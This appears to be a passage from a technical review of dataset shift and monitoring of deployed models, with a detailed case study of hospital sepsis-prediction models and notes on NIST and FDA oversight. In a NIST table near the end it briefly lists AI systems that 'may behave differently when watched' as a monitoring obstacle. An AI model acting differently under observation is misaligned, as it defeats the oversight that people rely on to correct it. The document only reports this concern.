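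The extra labels shortened the delay by a fifth in one test and about an eighth in the other. The gain depends on the second model's quality. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest. A poor labeller can slow the monitor down, because the combined estimate has a wider possible range than a plain error rate, and the confidence sequence must allow for that. Under concept shift, a second model that also learned the old meaning of the labels will miss many of the new errors. The estimate remains unbiased, but almost all the information about those errors comes from the few true labels.

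### Separating mild shifts from severe ones

An alarm about the error rate doesn't show what has changed. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to diagnose the change, by betting on conformal scores instead of errors. Each score measures how badly a prediction missed the truth. A new case's p-value is the share of scores at least as large as its own, counting its own score and those of the calibration cases, with ties broken at random. If the distribution is unchanged, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who bets on small p-values might multiply their wealth by 1.4 when p is 0.1 and by 0.6 when p is 0.9. This wealth is a conformal test martingale, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever grows c-fold while the distribution stays the same is at most 1/c.

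The ordinary version also responds to harmless changes. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, it behaved much the same under slow harmless drift as under slow harmful drift, and consistently detected only sharp drifts. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the calibration scores by an estimated density ratio, as in conformal prediction under covariate shift. Their main monitor tests whether P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are correct. A second monitor uses only the inputs. If only the input monitor raises an alarm, reweighting has corrected for the covariate shift. If both raise alarms, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too severe for reweighting. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the diagnosis is concept shift.

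In a test on survey data about medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 cases. The unweighted monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one adapted without raising any. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted monitor raised no alarm for moderate changes in brightness but did raise one at the most severe level.

They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift. The middle columns of the table give this delay for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two columns give it for versions that restart and average 20,000 cases between false alarms.

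| Data | Weighted martingale | Test by Podkopaev and Ramdas | Martingale, restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, the martingale detects the shift three to five times as fast as the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. With restarts, most of that advantage disappears, and on the bicycle data all of it does, although the martingale still takes much less computing time. Their test is designed to detect a higher rate of missed labels, while the martingale is designed to detect any change in the scores that reweighting can't explain.

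When type B grows to half of all cases in the running example, correct weights fully account for the change, so the weighted monitor should raise no alarm. Prediction sets would adapt to keep their hit rate, but the error rate of the model's single answers would still rise from 4.8% to 16%. A team that acts on single answers would also have to track that error rate. The diagnosis can also be wrong if inputs and labels change together, because both monitors would then react and the team would mistake the concept shift for a severe covariate shift.

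The false-alarm limit for the weighted version holds only if the estimated weights are correct. The theory also requires that a new case not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the omission while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. The covariate shift test in their experiments meets the condition, so those results still hold.

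### Adjusting prediction sets as labels arrive

A system can also use each new label to correct itself without ever deciding whether a shift has occurred. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. Their method keeps a working miss rate α_t, which determines how long the next set will be, and updates it after every label:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

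Here α is the desired miss rate, err_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.05 percentage points, so nine hits balance one miss.

If α_t falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer, cannot miss, and so pushes α_t up again. The reverse happens above 1. Because α_t stays within narrow bounds, the hits and misses must nearly balance, whatever the data do:

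|observed miss rate over T cases − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target hit rate of 90%. They plotted results for four stocks on which a fixed setting clearly failed. For one of these, the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed setting's hit rate fell far below target during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's hit rate over any 500 days stayed about as close to 90% as chance alone would allow. It also stayed close to the target on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, arranged by time zone to imitate the order of reporting.

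The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. For 500 cases, α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the bound allows the miss rate to differ from α by up to 36 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes about 18,000 cases. Even when the long-run average is exactly on target, the hit rate can be poor for a period. A hit rate of 92% in eleven months and 68% in the twelfth averages 90% over the year. A useless procedure could reach the same average by listing every answer 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

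Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a related criticism, which they credit to Bastani and colleagues, that the prediction sets might alternate between too large and too small, so that the errors cancel out without the method ever finding the right size. Their newer version runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that did well recently. Its guarantee applies to every period of a chosen length and depends on how fast the best setting changes within that period. The first cases after an abrupt change are still unprotected.

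### Labels that come late

All these methods can detect an error only after its label arrives. A model that handles 1,000 cases a day makes about 221 errors a day in the flipped world instead of 48. If labels take 30 days, the model will make about 5,200 extra errors before the first label from the flipped world arrives.

The false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas still holds when labels are delayed, since their monitor can process labels in late batches. Adaptive conformal inference depends more on getting labels quickly, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem. Delay can also distort the labeled sample. A lender may learn of a default within months but of a full repayment only after years, so the loans with known outcomes will at first include too many defaults.

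### Labels for only some decisions

Many labels exist only because somebody made a decision. A bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants, and a hospital gets a laboratory result only if a doctor orders the test. Suppose a ward has 500 severely ill patients and 500 others, and a model is wrong for 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. Its true error rate is 12.5%. If doctors test 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others, the 500 tested patients include 85 errors, or 17%. A change in testing habits could raise or lower this figure even if the model's true error rate stayed the same.

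If we know each patient's chance of being tested, we can correct the count by dividing each observed error by that chance. Each error among the severely ill then counts as 1/0.8 errors and each error among the others as 1/0.2, so the total is 80/0.8 + 5/0.2 = 125 errors in 1,000 patients, which matches the true number.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with the one for covariate shift, to estimate before deployment how a model will do at a new hospital:

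target risk = E_source[(q(X)/p(X)) × (D/π(X)) × loss]

The first factor is the density ratio between target and source. D is 1 if a case has a label and 0 if not, and π(X) is the probability that a source case with input X has a label. The estimator also predicts the loss for each target patient and uses the weighted labels to correct those predictions. This makes it less sensitive to errors in the estimated weights, because the remaining bias depends on products of errors in the estimator's different parts.

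They tested it on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained models at one hospital and estimated the models' risk at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. With simulated outcomes, for which the truth was known, the combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be clearly wrong.

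The methods sometimes disagreed on real laboratory results. For a blood marker of heart trouble at two of the hospitals, correcting only for missing labels gave a significantly lower error estimate than correcting for both problems. It is impossible to tell from these data which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no labels. The method also assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals and that the recorded inputs account for the doctors' choices. In simulations that broke either assumption, every estimator became increasingly biased.

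Monitoring with labels from deployment needs fewer assumptions than reweighting a fixed dataset. The labels come from the target distribution, so the estimate doesn't need a density ratio and concept shift doesn't bias it. The estimate still depends on each case's chance of being labelled, which can be hard to determine because doctors, for example, often order tests for reasons that aren't in the record. The surest solution is to choose some cases for labelling at random, which makes that chance known. This is easy for scans that a specialist can read again, but expensive for a lender, which would have to grant loans to applicants it expects to default.

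### Predictions that change the outcome

Using a model can change the label it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to deployment, which repeats each time developers retrain and redeploy the model. Some predictions turn out false because people act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often want to predict illness so that they can prevent it.

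Suppose a model raises 100 alarms, and 90 of those patients would fall ill without treatment. If the alarms lead to treatment that prevents illness in half of the 90, only 45 fall ill, and the share of alarms counted as correct drops from 90% to 45%. A monitor would show a serious decline in the model's performance because its alarms had helped patients. The labels accurately record what happened, but the team wanted to know what would have happened without the alarms.

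Other predictions fulfil themselves. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a prediction of how severe an illness is can affect the treatment, and so the patient's chance of survival. If doctors give up on patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die, and the monitor will count the predictions as correct.

A low error rate does not prove that a model does good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence outcomes, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, suppose patients fall ill with probability 0.8 − 0.5θ when the model announces a risk of θ, because a higher announced risk brings more treatment. If the model announces 80%, 40% of patients fall ill. After retraining on that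 result, it announces 40%, and 60% fall ill. Further retraining settles at 53%, where the announced risk equals the true rate. Announcing 100% would have been very inaccurate, but only 30% of patients would have fallen ill.

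## Observation of deployed systems: sepsis prediction in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment lowers the risk of death, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that estimates each patient's risk from their electronic record and alerts staff when the risk is high. Researchers have tested these systems at many hospitals, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, without controlling what changed between hospitals or over time.

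The best-studied sepsis prediction system is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. The score updates every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommends a value between 5 and 8.

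### Alerts during the first weeks of COVID-19

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

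| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of sepsis alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

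Part of the rise from 9% to 21% came from a fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and people waiting for a planned operation are mostly in fair health. One week after the first case, the hospitals had about 1,600 fewer patients than at the start of the comparison but only 42 fewer alerts. If none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

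### Which shifts fit the alert counts

These numbers are consistent with covariate shift. The wards lost relatively healthy surgical patients and gained people with fever and breathing trouble, so high scores would have become more common even if a patient with a given record was as likely to have sepsis as before. Wong and colleagues suggest that the cancelled operations and the sicker remaining patients explain the higher share of patients with alerts.

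The case also fits concept shift, because fever and rapid breathing that once suggested a bacterial infection might now come from the coronavirus. A patient with the same record would then be less likely to have bacterial sepsis.

Label shift alone doesn't explain the rise in alerts well. Michigan figures in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) imply that 79% of patients with sepsis and about 21% of other patients set off an alert at some point in their stay. If those rates stayed fixed, the proportion of patients with sepsis would have to rise from 5% to over half for the share of patients with alerts to more than double. The calculation is rough because it uses whole stays rather than days, but a rise that large isn't plausible. The cancelled operations also changed the mix of patients without sepsis, which pure label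 shift assumes stays the same.

In a 2021 letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give two explanations for what happened at Michigan. They attribute the spurious alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which would be a change in P(X). They also write that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which would be a change in P(Y|X). One co-author chaired the committee that switched the model off, so the account is first-hand, but the letter includes no error counts.

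The alert study can't show whether the alerts became more or less accurate, because it had no labels. Suppose 12% of the 953 alerts before the pandemic were correct, or about 114. The share of correct alerts then fell to 8% if all 410 additional alerts were false, or rose to 38% if they were all true. The hospitals would have recorded the same number of alerts in either case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate accuracy, and add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

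The type of shift also depends on the model's inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* classifies the arrival of COVID-19 pneumonia alongside bacterial pneumonia as concept shift. But if a sepsis model had coronavirus test results among its inputs, the new patients' data would differ from the old patients' data, and their arrival could count as covariate shift. The missing language column in the Puerto Rico example has the same effect.

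Whether an alert is correct also depends on what the hospital wants to detect. Severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, since the infection doesn't have to be bacterial. An alert for a patient with sepsis from COVID-19 would count as correct if the hospital wants to find every case of sepsis, but might count as false if it wants to find patients who need antibiotics.

### Causes that clinicians can recognise

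At Michigan, nurses raised the problem. They could see both the alert and the patient, which gave them a rough label within minutes, whereas a billing code for sepsis comes only later. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians watch for disagreement between a model's predictions and their own judgement, and ask whether anything about their practice has recently changed. They list common causes of dataset shift under technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Most of their examples can also be sorted by the distribution that changes:

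| Cause | Example from the letter | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory test | A more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, changes what a detectable level means | P(Y\|X) |
| Hospital merger | An urban hospital takes over rural practices | P(X) |
| New treatment | Statins make older predictions of heart disease unreliable | P(Y\|X) |
| Change in how common a disease is | An X-ray model does badly at hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia | P(Y), and P(X\|Y) if the types differ |
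| Payment rules | Reimbursement for sepsis leads to more documented cases | P(Y\|X), through the recorded label |
| New diagnostic criteria | Psychiatrists reclassify autism spectrum disorders | P(Y\|X), through the definition |

A detector that compares inputs could flag the merger but miss the new treatment, the payment rules and the new criteria, because all three can change the label while patients' records look the same. But someone in the hospital usually knows about such changes in advance, and that knowledge is easy to collect.

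The letter also describes how a routine update to the records software can change how a variable is defined, so that the model receives wrong inputs even though neither the patients nor their illnesses have changed. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan case extreme and warn that many causes of dataset shift are subtler.

### A low score before the pandemic

The alert study doesn't show whether the model got worse, but Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan had already measured its performance on patients from before the pandemic. Their evaluation, published in 2021 and described in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, used 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

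The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. At the same threshold, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis.

Epic objected to the description of its model as secret and said that hospital administrators can see the full formula and its inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That access makes the model easier to inspect, but a hospital can't tell from the formula alone how often the alerts will be right for its own patients.

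COVID-19 can't have caused the low score, because the patients were from 2018 and 2019. Michigan's patients might have differed from those in Epic's data in other ways, but the two evaluations also used different definitions of sepsis.

### Two meanings of the label

According to Singh, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These criteria combine signs in the record, such as an abnormal temperature or a failing organ, and a computer can apply them to every patient.

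The same patient may count as a case under one rule and not under the other. P(Y|X) therefore differs between the two evaluations even though the disease has not changed, just as it changes when a mail provider decides that newsletters are spam. Singh said that Epic's analysis "isn't wrong" and that the two sides define onset and timing differently, but he considers billing codes too imprecise to be clinically useful.

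*Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* supports that criticism. It found that only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases in its sample had the correct code in administrative data. If the medical chart didn't name the condition as sepsis, the probability of a correct code was 5.5%. A model trained on such codes learns mainly which patients doctors recognise as septic, but an alert would be most useful for the patients they overlook.

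Replacing billing codes with clinical criteria still leaves a choice among several sets of criteria. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 198,494 encounters at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The study used the second version of Epic's model, which ran without showing staff its scores.

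| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row, so the whole difference came from the rule for deciding who had sepsis and when it began. A hospital that compares its own AUROC with a vendor's could see a gap of nine points without any change in its patients. The hospital system had trained this model on Sepsis-3 labels, but the model ranked patients better under SEP-1 labels.

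### Predictions that follow the doctor's

A model can also do well in an evaluation by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor orders them, the score can rise, and the patient may meet the formal criteria for sepsis later. The prediction then counts as early and correct, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

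Researchers tested how the cutoff time affected the evaluation of a sepsis model, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest sepsis risk score up to a cutoff, then repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician was considering sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these treatments or tests came before the patient met the formal criteria.

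| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first treatment or test order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, which suggests that clinicians learned very little from the model that they hadn't already begun to act on.

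The figure may somewhat understate the model's performance, because the earlier cutoff leaves septic patients with fewer scores and so fewer chances of a high one. If every score were an independent random draw, a septic patient with 10 scores would have a higher maximum than a non-septic patient with 30 only a quarter of the time, and a useless model would have an AUROC of 0.25 on such patients. The effect is much smaller in practice because a real patient's successive scores are similar. But half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay of the others was 86 hours. Kamran and colleagues also ran analyses that adjusted for the amount of data available.

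### Differences between hospitals

The first version of the model did better at some hospitals than at others. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, searched for independent tests published up to August 2025. For the sepsis model, they pooled three studies with eleven sets of results and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

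Two of the eleven results come from Michigan and cover overlapping years, so some patients are counted twice. This matters little for the average, which is a poor guide to any one hospital because the review attributes 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences rather than sampling error.

The other nine results come from a study of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of encounters) and 0.72 at the two with the least (4.0% and 4.8%). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

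Differences in sepsis prevalence alone can't produce this pattern, because pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged. The hospitals must also differ in how the model's scores are distributed among patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients, and hospitals with more sepsis tend to have more of these patients. They suggest that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

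### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson says that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

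TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes the company's reply to the review, that most of the studies tested first-generation models. All three sepsis studies did. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the new one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of the model's second version. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. The AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. At every site, the new model scored higher than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and scored between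 0.65 and 0.84.

This comparison is stronger than any between separate studies because both models were tested on the same patients and labels. It also shows how much the AUROC depends on the patients and labels used. The first version had not changed, yet its AUROC at its best site was above the range Epic originally reported and far above the 0.54 at the worst of the nine hospitals.

Most of the improvement remains under the test that Kamran and colleagues introduced, which counts only predictions made before the first sign of clinical suspicion. The new model's AUROC fell by only one to three points, depending on the site. In Massachusetts, however, Dutta and colleagues found that it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

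Most alerts are still false: at thresholds that catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, even though both hospitals run the same product. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

Some of the difference in AUROC between the sites probably reflects how many easy cases each one has. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest scores, and the median visit at both lasted about five hours. Many of these were emergency visits by people who soon went home, and almost any model would rank them as low-risk. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above a short-stay patient like this 98% of the time, but above a seriously ill patient without sepsis only 70% of the time. If everyone without sepsis is seriously ill, the AUROC is 0.70. If 70% of them are short-stay patients and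 the rest are seriously ill, it is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.90.

Dutta and colleagues found the same effect in real data. With the Sepsis-3 labels, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission.

Wong and colleagues give further reasons for the variation. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward. The new model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who became septic in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan this excluded 30% of the sepsis cases, and the model's test scores don't reflect them.

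In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. They first evaluated it per patient, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, well within the range for tuned models.

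They then evaluated it hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-patient method does not count false alerts that septic patients set off long before sepsis begins, and most other patients leave within a few hours, so they have little time to set off a false alert.

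An hourly analysis is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues evaluated individual predictions at the four health systems and got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.86, higher than at the Boston hospitals. Local tuning might explain the gap, but the two teams also calculated their scores differently.

### Moving a model to new hospitals

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, performed well at hospitals not involved in its development. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The data came from pandemic years, so conditions at the new sites were not simply calmer than those in which the model was developed.

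But emergency departments have many easy cases, which raises the AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the share of alerts that are correct over all thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25. Even that is many times better than chance when sepsis is rare. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, discloses that several of the researchers had written software licensed to companies, including Cohere Med, which employed three of their co-authors.

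A neural network trained on American intensive care data performed much worse on German patients. The network estimates every hour whether sepsis will begin within six hours. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested it on BerlinICU, a dataset of 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units in Berlin from 2012 to 2021. The network's AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held out from training and 0.67 on the Berlin data.

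Both scores come from intensive care and the same evaluation method, so easy emergency cases can't explain the loss. But the label changed, because the Berlin data contained no culture results. Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection by antibiotics combined with a laboratory culture, whereas the researchers counted any course of antibiotics of at least three days. Some patients who received antibiotics as a precaution may therefore appear as cases.

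Differences in medical practice could also have lowered the score. The network's inputs include both the value of each measurement and whether it was taken. If one hospital orders a blood test only when a doctor is worried, the order itself is a warning sign, but it tells the network nothing in a hospital that runs the test on everyone each morning. Relabelling the American test patients by the Berlin rule would isolate the effect of the label, and training a second network on Berlin patients would show how hard sepsis is to predict in those patients.

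The scoring method also affected the AUROC in Berlin. When the researchers used a single prediction from six hours before onset, the AUROC for the same network and hospitals fell from 0.67 to 0.61.

The contrast with Sepsis Watch doesn't prove that Duke's model is more robust. Sepsis Watch was tested in emergency departments and the Berlin network in intensive care, where everyone is severely ill, and only the Berlin network was transferred from one country's health system to another's.

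### Telling a shift from a weak original test

If a sepsis model performs worse at a hospital than its vendor reported, either the patients differ or the vendor's test was too lenient. To find out which, the hospital can vary either the patients or the test while keeping the other fixed.

The Michigan data show how the score changes with the scoring rules on the same patients. When every prediction until discharge counted, the first version's AUROC was 0.87, higher than Epic had reported. It was 0.62 when only predictions made before sepsis onset counted, and 0.47 when only those made before the first treatment or test order counted. Epic's original test followed different rules from all three, but these results show that the choice of rules alone can move the score by more than the gap between Epic's range and Michigan's 0.63, so that gap could be explained without any shift.

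The nine-hospital study used the same model and evaluation method at every hospital, and the AUROC still varied by 18 points, so differences between hospitals also affect performance. A weak original test and a shift can occur together, and fixing one does not fix the other.

A change over time is better evidence of shift when the same hospital measures the same quantity before and after. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week for more than five months in 2024 and found no drift. The alert study did cover a sudden change, but it had no labels. The chest X-ray study from the same pandemic had labels, but none for the new disease.

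Even with labels, observation alone can't fully separate a change in patients from a change in what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis goes unsuspected and untreated is labeled healthy, and the model is scored as correct if it raised no alert. If alerts prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, some flagged patients become cases because of those orders, apart from any effect of treatment on the outcome. Wong and colleagues note that this could have inflated the new model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new model, which makes a large effect less likely, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model.

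Running a model silently, as the Massachusetts and Boston hospitals did, keeps its alerts from influencing the labels. Wong and colleagues could not do this for both versions because their hospitals relied on alerts for patient care. The labels can also miss sepsis that nobody treated, which physicians could identify by reviewing a random sample of charts.

Such a review could also have shown whether alerts in spring 2020 were less accurate than earlier ones. In the example where 12% of alerts are correct, reviewing about 40 alerts from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38%. Detecting a fall to 8% would take about 1,100 alerts from each period, which is roughly one day's alerts across the 24 hospitals. To distinguish concept shift from a change in the mix of patients, the reviewers would have to compare patients with similar records from before and after the first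 COVID-19 cases.

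## What practitioners report and what regulators require

People who run deployed AI systems often complain that they lack labels, which also made the sepsis alerts hard to judge. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects such complaints for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. Regulators have a related problem because they approve a model at one point in time and then need a rule for when to review it again.

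### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST team held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although NIST gives a total of over 250. The team also read 87 papers on monitoring, starting with 23 and adding others from reference lists and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own obstacles.

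| Category | Question | One reported obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few cases with reliable right answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who uses it and why |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Systems that may behave differently when watched |
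| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Rules that keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread too thinly for incident reports to capture |

Dataset shift mostly belongs to the first category. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. Others wanted a performance baseline and agreement on which deviations from it would trigger a review. The passage on drift quotes a paper by Dolin and colleagues on the difficulty of detecting changes in the data alone, but doesn't treat a change in the right answers as a separate problem.

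Participants raised concept shift indirectly, by complaining about missing "ground truth", meaning labels. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also reported a lack of agreed methods. They said it is often unclear what to monitor, measures made for one use don't carry over to another, and nobody has a plan for responding to an anomaly. Some obstacles were commercial or organisational. Customers may not pay for monitoring, companies have little reason to report incidents, and one participant said an organisation can take months to approve a field study.

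This is good evidence that experienced people run into these obstacles, but not of how many do or how often a shift harms a deployed system. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. The moderators asked directly for gaps, barriers and concerns, so a long list was to be expected. The team took notes instead of recording the sessions and kept the speakers anonymous, so no outsider can check a complaint against the system it came from. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 said they deployed or distributed AI systems (they could choose several roles).

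Practitioners who complain that no method exists may also just not know of one. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing a suggestion that people may overlook useful research because it uses different terms. For example, the sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas detect a rise in the error rate with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. But those tests need labels, so the complaint about missing labels deserves to be taken most seriously.

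### How American device approval meets shift

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale. Each decision covers a specific device and intended use. The manufacturer generally needs a new review if it makes a change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that the FDA's quality rules tie new verification after release to a design change, but performance can drift without one. A change in the patients, or in what counts as the disease, does not change the device's design. Lenz is writing about generative AI, but the point applies equally to a frozen classifier in the flipped world. Manufacturers must also investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can learn of concept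 shift from these reports, but only after someone has noticed the harm and connected it with the software.

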